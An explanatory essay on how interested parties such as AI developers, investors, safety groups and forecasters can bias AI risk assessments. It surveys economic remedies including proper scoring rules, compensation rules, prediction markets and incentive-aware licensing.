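# Designing AI risk assessments that resist manipulation by interested parties

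## Why honest risk estimates are hard to get

An AI risk assessment is a judgement of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause some harm, and how bad that harm would be. The harm can range from a chatbot helping someone make a weapon to human extinction. Governments use these assessments when writing laws, and companies use them when deciding whether to release a model. An assessment may be a single probability, a safety-test result, a scientific panel's report or a company's own account of its product.

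Most of the people who can make a good assessment are *interested parties*, meaning people or organizations that gain or lose by what the assessment concludes. The engineers who built a system know it best, but their employer sells it. Researchers who study catastrophic risk often depend on grants from people who already think the risk is serious. A party's *stake* is what it gains or loses from the decision that follows the assessment, and *strategic manipulation* means distorting the assessment for gain.

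Economists have studied this problem since at least the early 1980s, usually using salesmen, regulated firms and biased advisers as examples. AI is a hard case because a few companies hold much of the evidence, and because the worst outcomes have never happened, so nobody has a track record of predicting them.

### Who gains from which answer

Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI companies flood the debate with possible future risks, which is close to the reverse of how cigarette makers understated the dangers of what they sold. When tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, they decided to answer unwelcome findings by asking for more research.

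Critics have suggested several reasons an AI company might want its product to sound deadly. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) collects them in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* and thinks they are all false. One is that customers will assume a system clever enough to kill everyone can also do their office work. Another is that news coverage of extinction leaves less room for plagiarism and water use. A third is that if the technology is too dangerous for most firms, governments may allow only a few well-connected ones to build it. Rivals also accuse each other of exploiting fear. In spring 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, limited access to its Mythos cybersecurity tool because it was too powerful for wide release. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called this "fear-based marketing", and Fast Company Middle East noted that OpenAI soon restricted a security tool of its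 own.

The same companies also have strong reasons to play down danger, because regulation, delayed releases and nervous customers all cost money. Both incentives were visible in October 2026, when Anthropic filed to go public. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reported that the risk factors section ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlighted its warning to investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the company wanted to sound as normal as possible and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot".

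Both readings may be right. A warning in a share prospectus helps protect a company from lawsuits by its shareholders, while real alarm could hurt the share price. The company's stake also depends on its audience. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, warn that others may now compare the records companies produce under state AI laws with what those companies tell investors and customers. So a reader who knows that a developer has a stake still can't tell which way to correct its estimate.

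Other parties are no simpler:

- **Investors** want regulators to stay calm and customers to believe that the technology is enormously powerful.
- **Safety groups** attract donations and attention when the danger looks large, though a group that wants ministers to listen may tone its estimate down.
- **Critics** who work on present harms lose the floor when extinction dominates, so they gain from a low estimate of distant risks and a high one of today's.
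- **Governments** racing a foreign rival want reasons to keep going, while an agency seeking new powers or a bigger budget wants reasons to worry.
- **Funders** have earlier grants to justify, and the people they pay know it.

*Interest* here means only a motive. Whether developers do in fact inflate or downplay is a question for evidence about their conduct.

### Three ways to bend an assessment

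The crudest way to manipulate a risk assessment is to misreport. An expert who believes that a risk is 10% can say 2% or 40%, and nobody can prove the lie because nobody else can see the belief. The motive can be reputation rather than money. Carvalho and Larson (2012), in *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool*, describe two such motives. Experts who want to protect a reputation tend to forecast close to the expected consensus, while those who want to build one tend to overstate whatever they think the consensus will understate.

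A developer can bias a risk assessment without saying anything false by choosing which results to publish. Suppose it has a noisy test for some dangerous ability, and each run on its new model flags danger with probability 0.6. It runs the test five times, independently, and publishes only a pass. The chance that all five runs flag danger is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so the developer has a genuine pass to publish about 92% of the time.

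A pass that a developer picks from several test runs is very weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a reader thinks a model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and that a dangerous model fails the test 60% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. A pass from a single run should lower the reader's probability of danger from 50% to about 31%. A pass picked from five runs should lower it only to about 48%, because a dangerous model would almost always pass at least once in five runs. A reader who mistakes the picked pass for a single run will still lower it to 31%, so the developer benefits from an estimate that is about 17 percentage points too low.

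Selection takes many forms. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the examples of a study that collects eight outcome measures but reports only the two with significant effects, and a team that runs three trials but publishes only the one that came out well. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological danger, notes that companies have sometimes tried several variants of a model on a benchmark (a standard test) or compared their models with rivals' outdated scores.

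An interested party can also shape the question or the panel before anyone makes an estimate, or the wording afterwards. The answer to "How risky is AI?" depends on whose risk counts. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else. Securities law calls for that focus on investors, so the complaint applies more to the question than to Anthropic's answer. Whoever appoints a panel can choose members whose views are already known, and whoever controls the text can soften a sentence later. *Silent Revision* (2026) measures such changes to the text by comparing successive versions of developers' safety frameworks with the developers' own accounts of what they changed.

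### Advice that nobody can check

In the model presented in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), an adviser with a stake in the listener's decision can at best name a range in which the truth lies. The model covers what economists call cheap talk, where sending a message does not itself make the adviser better or worse off and nobody can verify what it says. Under the model's assumptions, the best available advice becomes more useful as the two parties' preferences come closer.

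A numerical example adapted from Wolitzky (2024), *Lecture 4*, shows why honest risk estimates are hard to get. In the example, a model's danger is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A regulator wants the strictness of the safeguards to equal the danger. An adviser, who alone knows the danger, wants them stricter by an amount *b*. Each loses the square of the difference between the strictness chosen and the strictness they wanted.

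If the regulator believed every figure, the adviser would add *b* to each. The regulator would expect this and subtract *b*, the adviser would then add more, and precise figures would become meaningless. The adviser can still credibly report a range. With *b* = 0.1, the most informative arrangement has two messages, "low" for a danger below 0.3 and "high" for anything above. The regulator sets safeguards at the midpoint of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. An adviser who sees a danger of exactly 0.3 would like safeguards of 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints. The adviser therefore has no reason to lie, preferring the "low" response when the danger is below 0.3 and the "high" response when it is above.

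The number of messages the adviser can use shrinks quickly as interests diverge. It is at most seven at *b* = 0.01 and three at 0.05. From 0.25 upward there is only one, so the advice carries no information. Each range is also wider than the one below it by 4*b*, so an adviser who leans towards caution is vaguest about the greatest dangers. A developer who wants lax rules has the opposite bias and is vaguest at the bottom of the scale, where "the risk is low" covers a wide range of risk levels. In this model both sides would be better off with more precise advice, but the adviser has no way to make it credible.

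An interested party can sometimes be believed when it ranks options it has no preference between. Wolitzky's lecture includes a model by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and cares only that the buyer takes one. The seller can believably say which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By the same reasoning, a developer with no preference about which of two dangers a regulator tackles first could believably say which is worse, but its estimates of how large each one is could still be useless.

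### When silence gives bad news away

An interested party that can withhold information but cannot lie, however, has reason to disclose everything. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with a box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller may label the box with the exact number, label it with a minimum or leave it unlabelled. A buyer who sees no label should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". A buyer who reads "at least six" should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Since buyers assume the lowest number consistent with what the seller discloses, the seller discloses the full number.

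Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for what he called persuasion games, where the interested party might be a salesman or a regulated firm. If the result held for AI, regulators would hardly need to compel disclosure. A developer that published no results on biological weapons would appear to have bad ones, so every developer with better results would hurry to publish.

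As Grossman and Milgrom state, the argument assumes that the interested party cannot lie, that checking and communicating are free, and that the listener knows the other side has the information and draws the sceptical conclusion. Milgrom points out that his proof in effect lets the buyer verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know".

Nearly all of these conditions hold less well for AI. Outsiders often do not know which tests a developer ran. The trick in the earlier example works because the number of runs is private. A reader who knew of five runs and saw one pass would presume that the other four failed. A developer may also say nothing about a risk because it never tested for it. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008), a later survey of these models, raises the question of whether sellers who must pay for tests will do too few or too many.

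Published test results are hard to check. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected public results for 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark and found that 98.2% of them had results from only one party. Where both a developer and an outsider had reported, the developers' entries gave none of the basic details needed to repeat the test, and the outsiders' entries gave 16.6% of them. Safety benchmarks do better in one respect, because only 0.8% of their results come from the developer alone, compared with 15.1% for benchmarks of agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own).

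Readers' limited attention also makes honest risk estimates hard to get. Milgrom shows that if a buyer can take in only *k* facts out of a larger number, there is an equilibrium (a stable pattern of behaviour) in which the salesman always reports the *k* most favourable. A regulator with one afternoon to read a long technical document is in roughly the same position as that buyer.

Some omissions are accidental, which makes deliberate ones harder to identify. *Silent Revision* describes how people writing a list of changes can leave some out through inattention, because they know what they meant to change but may not notice what else changed. Inattention gives no reason for omissions to favour one direction, though, so a consistent bias would need another explanation. One possible explanation is that developers may be reluctant to reveal stress test results that point to inadequate safeguards,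 as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) observes.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from situations where people can lie without penalty to ones where they can't lie at all. Claims about AI risk fall along it, from test scores, which an outsider with access could check, to statements like "I think the chance is 5%", which nobody can check.

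### Rival advocates

Courts instead let opposed parties argue. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines whether such competition brings out all the relevant information when the evidence is verifiable. Competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is well informed and suitably suspicious. Otherwise it is generally not enough, though it helps when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the central condition, which is that some party must want the truth known, whatever it is.

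Two advocates with opposing interests can meet that condition. Whether the decision-maker's estimate is too low or too high, one of them gains by producing evidence that corrects it. But both need to have the evidence, and in AI one side usually has it and can withhold it. *Silent Updates* (2026) describes providers that publish extensive transparency documents while their contracts restrict outside testing. Cohere's terms of use, for instance, limit benchmarking, and in July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause on competing products, which press reports linked to benchmarking.

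Rivals may not correct each other's risk estimates when they benefit from the same answer. If a developer and a safety group both gain from a high estimate, their agreement is weak evidence for it, and the party with a motive to dispute it may have no data.

### Rules that reward honesty

*Elicitation* is a procedure for getting people to state what they believe, usually as a probability. Designing such procedures is part of *mechanism design*, the branch of economics that starts with a desired result and looks for rules that will lead self-interested people to produce it. A procedure is *incentive-compatible* if each participant does best by reporting honestly.

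In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues apply this way of thinking to AI tests. A developer that knows which tasks are in a test will train for them. The paper proves that no fixed, published test can reliably prevent this when the evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter. If the evaluator instead draws a task at random from a hidden set, the developer does best by preparing for every task it thinks might come up. The advantage wears off as repeated rounds reveal the set, unless the evaluator keeps adding to it.

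For probabilities the standard tool is a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that pays for forecasts once the outcome is known and gives the honest probability the best expected score. The simplest version charges a quadratic penalty. Let *r* be the reported probability of an event. The forecaster pays (1 − *r*)² if the event happens and *r*² if it does not. A forecaster who really believes the probability is *p* expects to pay

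*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

The term *p*(1 − *p*) does not depend on the report. The other term is zero when *r* = *p* and positive otherwise, so reporting *r* instead of *p* raises the expected penalty by (*r* − *p*)². Someone who believes the probability is 10% but reports 30% has an expected penalty of 0.13 instead of 0.09.

Squaring the distance between report and outcome matters. If the penalty were the plain distance, 1 − *r* when the event happens and *r* when it doesn't, a forecaster who believes the risk is 10% would expect a penalty of 0.18 for reporting 10% and only 0.10 for reporting zero. This seemingly fair rule would reward people for rounding small risks down to nothing, which is a bad property in a field concerned with unlikely disasters.

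The proof that proper scoring rules encourage honesty assumes that forecasters care only about the expected payment. At $1,000 per unit of penalty, exaggerating a risk from 10% to 30% costs $40 on average, which an expert whose shares or grant depend on the answer will hardly notice. Such an expert needs a further payment to offset that stake. The rules also can't be applied until the outcome is known, and nobody would be left to collect the payment for correctly forecasting extinction.

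### Lying and sincere bias

A proper scoring rule rewards people for reporting what they believe, but it doesn't correct mistaken beliefs. An engineer who has spent ten years among optimistic colleagues may sincerely put a risk at 1%, and will report 1% under such a rule. People who already fear AI are more likely to join a safety group, so the group's average estimate can be high even if every member reports honestly.

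People arguing publicly about developers' motives often conflate the two. Alexander argues that the alarm is sincere. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was debating the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without a company affiliation, over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of control. Financial stakes don't neatly predict opinions either. Yann LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and says he is not worried.

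This is good evidence against a plot, because views that people held before the company existed can't have been invented to raise its share price. It is weaker evidence that the estimates are right, since early, sincere opinions can be mistaken. It also doesn't refute the claim by Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, that the warnings help to sell the technology, "intentional or not". A warning can be sincere, profitable and true at once. The campaign group Fight for the Future takes roughly this line in its *Statement* (2026), distrusting the companies' leaders while urging people to take the danger seriously.

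The right remedy depends on whether a wrong estimate is a lie or a sincere error. Payments and penalties can deter lying, but they do little about sincere errors until outcomes are known. Before then, the correction has to come from evidence or from people with different views. Selective reporting can be either dishonest or sincere. Suppose the staff of the developer with five noisy runs honestly believe that every run that flagged danger was badly set up. If they discard those runs, they will still have a passing run to publish 92% of the time. A rule set in advance that they must report every run works equally well whether they are sincere or dishonest.

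## Paying an expert who has a stake in the decision

A proper scoring rule can fail when the forecast decides something the forecaster cares about. Suppose a regulator will delay the release of an AI model if an expert reports a 10% or higher chance of a serious incident. The expert believes the chance is 20% and will gain $1 million if the release goes ahead, perhaps from shares in the developer. Assume for now that everyone eventually learns whether the incident happened, whatever the regulator decides.

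The regulator charges the quadratic penalty described earlier, multiplied by *k* dollars. Reporting *r* instead of the true belief *p* costs the expert an extra *k*(*r* − *p*)² on average. To get the model released, the expert only has to report slightly less than 10%. That lie costs about *k* × 0.1², or 0.01*k*, and brings in $1 million, so honesty pays better only if *k* is at least about $100 million. Few experts would agree to such terms, because someone who honestly reported 20% would owe $64 million if the incident happened and $4 million if it didn't.

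The required *k* becomes impractically large closer to the threshold. An expert who believes 11% needs to misreport by only one percentage point, which costs 0.0001*k*, so *k* must reach about $10 billion. At 10.1% it must reach $1 trillion, and at exactly 10% no penalty is large enough.

But lies close to the threshold also do the least harm. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) points out that a decision-maker is indifferent between two options at the point where it switches from one to the other. If the regulator chose 10% because the costs of delay and release balance there, then releasing a model with a 10.1% risk is only slightly worse than delaying it. With a *k* of $100 million, only experts who believe the risk is between 10% and 20% would still lie.

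### Offsetting the stake

Boutilier's own example is a mayor who must choose between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony. The mayor asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain, and the forecaster is related to the owner of the hall. The proposed solution is a *compensation rule*, a payment that cancels the expert's stake in the decision. The decision-maker works out an ordinary proper score from the report and the outcome, then subtracts whatever the expert gains from the decision that the report led to. Boutilier calls the expert's total the *net score*:

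payment = proper score − gain from the decision

net score = payment + gain from the decision = proper score

Since the net score is just a proper score, the expert does best by being honest.

In the release example, taking $1 million from the expert after a release creates the same incentives as paying the expert $1 million after a delay. Suppose the regulator pays for delays and sets *k* at only $100,000. An expert who believes 20% and reports it gets $1 million in compensation and expects a penalty of $16,000. If the same expert instead reports just under 10%, they get $1 million from the shares and expect a penalty of $17,000. The expert now does $1,000 better by being honest, and honesty would still be better with a smaller *k*.

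Boutilier proves that every compensation rule that makes honesty optimal is a proper score minus the expert's gain from the decision, so any such rule requires knowing the expert's stake. The regulator can't rely on asking the expert, because an expert who will be paid the value of the stake after each delay would profit by exaggerating it. Records may show the expert's shareholdings, but they won't show whether the expert hopes for a job with the developer.

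Suppose the regulator believes the stake is $900,000 when it is really $1 million. The expert still gains $100,000 from release. With *k* at $100,000, everyone who believes the risk is 10% or more would now lie, because even an expert certain of an incident would lose only $81,000 by reporting just under 10%. Larger penalties narrow the range of beliefs that experts would misreport:

| Penalty scale *k* | Beliefs misreported if the regulator ignores the stake | Beliefs misreported if the offset is $100,000 too small |
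|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10% to 42% | 10% to 20% |
| $100 million | 10% to 20% | 10% to 13.2% |
| $1 billion | 10% to 13.2% | 10% to 11% |
| $10 billion | 10% to 11% | 10% to 10.3% |

If the offset is $100,000 too large, the expert prefers a delay and will exaggerate the risk when they believe it is just below the threshold. With *k* at $100 million, this happens when they believe the risk is between about 6.8% and 10%.

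Boutilier proves a general version of this result. If the decision-maker knows each of the expert's possible gains to within *δ*, the expert can gain at most 2*δ* by lying, and the largest worthwhile lie grows with the square root of *δ*. So an offset that covers 90% of the stake narrows the ranges in the table only by a factor of about three.

An expert can also refuse to take part. Someone who expects the regulator to release the model anyway has no reason to accept a rule that takes away $1 million after a release. To guarantee that the expert takes part, the regulator must leave them at least as well off as they would be under the decision they like best. Here that means paying $1 million for each delay, plus a flat fee of up to $25,000 to cover the expected penalty for an honest report when *k* is $100,000. Boutilier therefore advises decision-makers to consult experts who share their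 interests, who have little at stake, or whom they can require to answer.

Keeping the threshold secret helps a little, because an expert who doesn't know it can't tell which false reports will change the decision. But an expert who can guess roughly where it is will still skew reports near that point.

### Stakes the regulator doesn't know

*Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) studies payment rules that would keep a disinterested expert honest, in settings where the decision-maker does not know the experts' stakes. It proves that if experts have stakes of their own, however small, no finite budget can rule out manipulation under these rules unless the decision ignores the experts altogether.

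Very small lies cost the expert almost nothing under a proper scoring rule. With the quadratic penalty, a lie one-tenth the size costs one-hundredth as much. If the decision responds smoothly to the forecast, the smaller lie still brings one-tenth of the gain, so the expert can always gain from a small enough lie.

Wüthrich and colleagues also show how much manipulation must remain. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the decision can differ from the one that honest reports would have produced by at least

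(total stakes ÷ budget) × sensitivity.

The total stakes are what all the experts together would gain from each unit of change in the decision. Sensitivity measures how strongly the decision responds to their reports. If the decision rises linearly with the average forecast of *n* experts, with slope *ℓ*, the sensitivity is about *ℓ*²/*n*. For decisions of roughly this type, the three researchers describe a payment rule that comes close to the bound. It concentrates the rewards for accuracy on the range of forecasts where the decision is most sensitive.

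A gradual response is harder to manipulate than a sharp threshold because the slope is squared. Suppose the length of the delay rises in proportion to the reported risk, from nothing at 0% to its maximum at 100%, and the maximum delay would cost the expert $1 million. With *k* at $100 million, the expert does best by understating the risk by half a percentage point, which shortens the delay by 0.5% of the maximum. Under the original threshold and the same *k*, an expert who believed the risk was 19% could have avoided the delay entirely.

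Now suppose the delay rises from zero at 5% to its maximum at 15%, so the slope is ten times steeper. An expert who believes the probability is 12% gains ten times as much from each point of shading and will report 7%. Each of those five points also shortens the delay ten times as much as before, so the delay falls by half of the maximum, a hundred times the earlier reduction. A threshold is the extreme case, since the decision jumps there. Wüthrich and colleagues show that if the jump is of size *d*, manipulation can always shift the decision by at least *d*/16, whatever the budget.

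A gradual response also weakens the effect of honest warnings, and some decisions are all or nothing. For those, the regulator could release a model with a probability that falls as the forecast risk rises. This fits the mathematics, but a regulator that decided by lottery would have trouble defending itself after an accident.

Under the bound, larger panels also offer more protection if total stakes stay the same, since sensitivity then falls as *n* rises. But twenty employees with equal shareholdings have twenty times the total stake of one, which cancels the benefit of averaging their forecasts. New panel members help if they have little to gain. Splitting a fixed budget among more people also gives each of them less reason to work hard on the forecast, as Wüthrich and colleagues acknowledge.

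### When the stake is a bribe

Manipulation is easier to prevent when the stake comes from a bribe, because the briber has to pay for it. Wüthrich and colleagues imagine a city that will spend between $30 million and $130 million on flood barriers, depending on experts' average forecast of a severe flood. A construction company earns a 5% profit on whatever the city spends and can offer experts a share of that spending.

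The company would owe the experts their share even on the $30 million the city would have spent anyway. If the city pays enough for accuracy, a bribe shifts the forecast too little to recover its cost, so a rational company offers none. A budget of $100 million is enough with one expert, $5 million with 20, and $1 million with 100. More experts help here because the company's profit stays the same however many people it must bribe. With 20 experts and $5 million, an expert who forecasts a 90% chance of a flood would receive about $125,000 if it came and $50,000 if it didn't.

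These budgets depend on the form of the bribe. A company that paid experts only for spending above $30 million would buy the same influence for less, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

### Prediction markets

Prediction markets let people bet on future events. A share might pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so traders read a price of 20 cents as a 20% probability. Anyone who thinks the price is wrong can profit by correcting it. An interested party might also trade at a loss to move the price, if the resulting decision is worth more to them than the loss. Critics raised this fear in 2003 about the Policy Analysis Market, a planned US market on geopolitical events that was later cancelled.

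Early research was reassuring. In a laboratory experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006), some traders received an extra payment that depended on the market price. They bid higher, but the other traders allowed for this and prices were no less accurate. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) presents a model in which manipulation can improve prices. A manipulator loses money to better-informed traders, so the prospect of manipulation gives people a reason to become informed. In the model, the other traders don't know which price the manipulator wants.

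But Porter later co-wrote *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011), which presented laboratory evidence against the view that these markets withstand manipulation.

In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) report the first large field experiment on the question, which covered 817 markets on the website Manifold, many of them about AI. They chose at random which markets to bet up by five percentage points, which to bet down by five, and which to leave alone. The bets opened a gap of 10 points between the raised and lowered markets. Other traders only partly corrected the prices, and the gap was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60.

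Rasooly and Rozzi argue that manipulated prices can persist because traders have limited money and also learn from the price. A trader who sees a manipulated price of 25% may take it as evidence that others know something, and so leave it alone. In their simulations, traders who adopted the market price as their own belief never corrected it. The field results fit this account. Over the first week, other traders reversed 33% of the price change in markets with an above-median number of traders and 17% in the rest. They reversed 47% where the forecasting site Metaculus carried the same question, compared with 23% elsewhere, although that difference was only weakly significant.

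The markets in this experiment were small, with 27 traders on average. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any that would have cost more than about $2 to move by five points. A trader who noticed the change could usually expect to win well under a dollar by reversing it, so few had much reason to look. Hanson and Oprea's argument depends on profits large enough to attract informed traders. A follow-up in 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars gave broadly similar results, but its trades cost only about $16 on average. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the thinly traded markets that cover most AI questions, but weaker evidence about a presidential election market with millions of dollars in it. It also tested only small changes, which traders may find more believable than large ones. Even so, a five-point shift would take a 12% forecast below the regulator's threshold.

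Suspicion of manipulation can do harm even when nobody attempts it. In an experiment by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (*Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, 2021), decision-makers made too little use of market prices when manipulators were present. They also chose worse policies when they merely suspected manipulation.

Traders can also distort the evidence that other people use. In July 2017 an unknown pollster called Delphi Analytica published a survey that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. The price of a bet on Stabenow's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 and ended the day at 70. A political scientist who investigated thought the pollster mainly wanted attention, but anyone who knew the poll was fake could have profited from the fall.

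### Contest prizes

Forecasting tournaments can create a stake even for people who don't care about the subject. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) simulated a five-question tournament with prizes for the top three. One forecaster knew the true odds and competed against 30 others. Reporting those odds honestly won this forecaster a prize 13.46% of the time. Distorting one answer raised the chance to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%.

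Distorting a forecast lowers the forecaster's average score but makes the score more variable, and only unusually good scores win prizes. If everyone in a contest thinks a disaster has a 2% chance, a forecaster can stand out by saying 30% instead, and will win if the disaster happens. Longer contests reduce the problem. In the simulations, most of the benefit of distorting a single answer was gone after about ten questions.

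Contests also discourage people from sharing what they know. A Metaculus tournament on AI progress offered $50,000 in prizes and attracted few forecasts in its first round, so the organisers began to require at least three comments from each participant. One of the site's top ten forecasters told Sempere and Lawsen that they had been commenting less, especially when money was at stake, because they did better by keeping their insights to themselves.

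Small details of scoring can create a much larger distortion. Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, averaged each person's penalty over the time a question stayed open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year. If the event happens, the question closes and the forecast from those two weeks determines the whole score. If it doesn't, those two weeks count for only 2/52 of the score. A forecaster who believes 10% therefore minimizes their expected penalty by initially reporting about 74%. Weighting each day by the full planned length of the question fixes this. The company behind the site told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flaw and used a proper rule on its in-house platform for its best forecasters.

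Sempere and Lawsen suggest awarding prizes by lottery, with more tickets for better scores, to remove the incentive to gamble for a top place. Any improvement in the expected score then raises the chance of winning. They also suggest paying groups for their joint accuracy, so that members gain by sharing information. Neither change helps much if forecasters mainly want the reputation that comes with first place.

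### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can be wrong because people acted on it. In Sempere and Lawsen's Ebola example, different forecasts may provoke different responses, and the forecast that leads to the fewest deaths may not be the most accurate.

Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. Suppose a regulator will require safeguards for a model if the forecast risk of a serious incident is 10% or more. The actual risk is 20% without safeguards and 2% with them. Any forecast below 10% is then too low, because the risk stays at 20%, and any forecast of 10% or more is too high, because the risk falls to 2%. Under the quadratic penalty, even an expert with no stake in the decision does best by reporting exactly 10%, although the risk is then 2%.

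The regulator can avoid this by asking for two forecasts, one for each decision, but it will see only the outcome of the decision it takes. An expert who wants safeguards can say that the risk without them is 90%, and the regulator will impose them and never see what would have happened without them. Boutilier sets this problem aside by assuming that the outcome becomes known either way, as in the release example.

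Random decisions partly solve this problem. The regulator could ignore the forecast 1% of the time, release the model without safeguards, and multiply the expert's penalty by 100 in those cases. The expected penalty for exaggeration would then be the same as if the regulator always saw the outcome. However, even when the expert called a model dangerous, the regulator would still release it without safeguards 1% of the time.

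Forecasters may also be able to cause the event they predict. Wüthrich and colleagues describe an employee who forecasts that a software release will be late and then sabotages it to collect the reward. They cite a 2009 result by Shi, Conitzer and Guo that preventing such behaviour among *n* forecasters may cost up to *n* times as much as paying forecasters who can't affect the outcome. An AI developer's safety staff can affect the outcome, because their work influences whether an incident happens.

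### Making developers bet on their tests

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann et al., 2026) proposes using the developer's stake instead of offsetting it. A developer pays a fee to enter the market and chooses from a menu of licences. Each licence sets how much revenue the developer may earn, up to a cap, based on how the model performs in the regulator's tests. The regulator designs the menu so that a developer with a non-compliant model can't expect to recover the fee, while one with a compliant model can expect a profit. Developers who know that their models fall short will then stay out, so the regulator can infer what they know from their decision not to enter.

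Suppose the law requires a model to behave safely in more than 90% of some class of situations. The entry fee is $9 million, and the licence allows $10 million of revenue if the model passes a randomly chosen test and nothing if it fails. A developer who knows its model passes 95% of the time expects $9.5 million in revenue and enters, while one who knows its model passes 80% of the time expects $8 million and stays out. The regulator doesn't need to know either pass rate in advance.

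Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme can separate compliant from non-compliant models only if the non-compliant ones form a closed and convex set. Convex means that a random mixture of non-compliant models must also be non-compliant. Suppose a rule forbids lending models from wrongly refusing many more women than men, or many more men than women. A developer with two models that break the rule in opposite directions could choose between them at random for each applicant, and the mixture would comply because the errors would balance. No menu of licences can then exclude both models and still admit every compliant one. A minimum standard for accuracy doesn't have this problem, because mixing two inaccurate models can't produce an accurate one.

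One test of the scheme used image classifiers that had to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The non-compliant model often relied on the background of the picture. With an entry fee of 15 units and a revenue cap of 250, the compliant model's licence eventually reached the cap, while the non-compliant model never earned back its fee. The demonstration was small, the defect was known, and the regulator could collect as many test results as it needed.

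For catastrophic risks, the proposal has two main weaknesses. It can reveal what a developer expects from repeatable tests, but a model may behave differently in use than in tests. It also assumes that the developer gains only licensed revenue. In the example above, the developer with the 80% model expects to lose $1 million by entering, but it would enter anyway if being on the market also raised the total value of its shares by $5 million.

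### Paying someone else

One objection to all these payment schemes is that developers' stakes are far larger than anything a regulator could pay. The penalty needed in the release example grows in proportion to the stake. If a release were worth $1 billion to the forecaster, *k* would have to be $100 billion for someone whose true estimate was 20% to report it honestly. Offsetting the stake instead would mean paying $1 billion for every delay. That would also leave the developer equally well off whether its model passed or failed, which would remove one of its reasons for making the model safe.

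The usual reply is that a regulator can pay independent assessors instead. An assessor who would gain only $1,000 from a release needs a *k* of $100,000 if their belief is 20%, and $10 million if it is 11%. Offsetting such a small stake would cost almost nothing. This works well for the forecast itself and fits Boutilier's advice to choose experts with small stakes.

Paying independent assessors for accuracy protects the forecast better than the evidence behind it. The assessors may have to rely on the developer for test results and access to the model, and a scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts doesn't stop the developer from selecting what they see. The developer can also give them a stake, for example through the prospect of a job or further contracts. This may cost the developer very little, so the result about bribes offers limited protection. Paying for accuracy therefore makes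 most sense where the regulator can also compel the developer to hand over all its test results, including unfavorable ones.

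## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and forecasts that cannot be checked

A regulator that can settle up with forecasters only if humanity survives gives them a reason to report that there is no risk of extinction. Suppose it applies the quadratic penalty to forecasts of human extinction by 2100. It can collect the *r*² that a forecaster who reported *r* owes if humanity survives, but not the (1 − *r*)² owed if it doesn't. For a forecaster who believes the probability is *p*, the expected penalty is therefore

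(1 − *p*)*r*²,

which is smallest at *r* = 0 for every *p* below 1. Someone who believes 10% expects to lose 0.009 by saying so and nothing by saying zero.

The regulator could collect the extinction penalty in advance. The forecaster would pay (1 − *r*)² now, and if humanity survived, the two sides would settle the difference between that payment and the survival penalty. Someone who reports 10% would pay 0.81 now and get 0.80 back in 2100. In theory, this restores the incentive to be honest, because the expected total is the same as under the ordinary rule. But a forecaster who expects to be dead by 2100 and doesn't care about leaving a refund to their heirs will consider only the payment due now, which is smallest for a report of 100%.

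### Paying people to predict each other

*Reciprocal scoring* avoids the wait by paying forecasters for predicting other forecasters' estimates. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes recruiting people who have forecast accurately before and dividing them into two teams that cannot talk to each other. Everyone submits a forecast, and the organiser can calculate each person's payment the same day from how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If one team's median for some disaster is 3%, a member of the other team who said 4% has a squared error of 0.0001, and one who said 13% has a squared error of 0.01.

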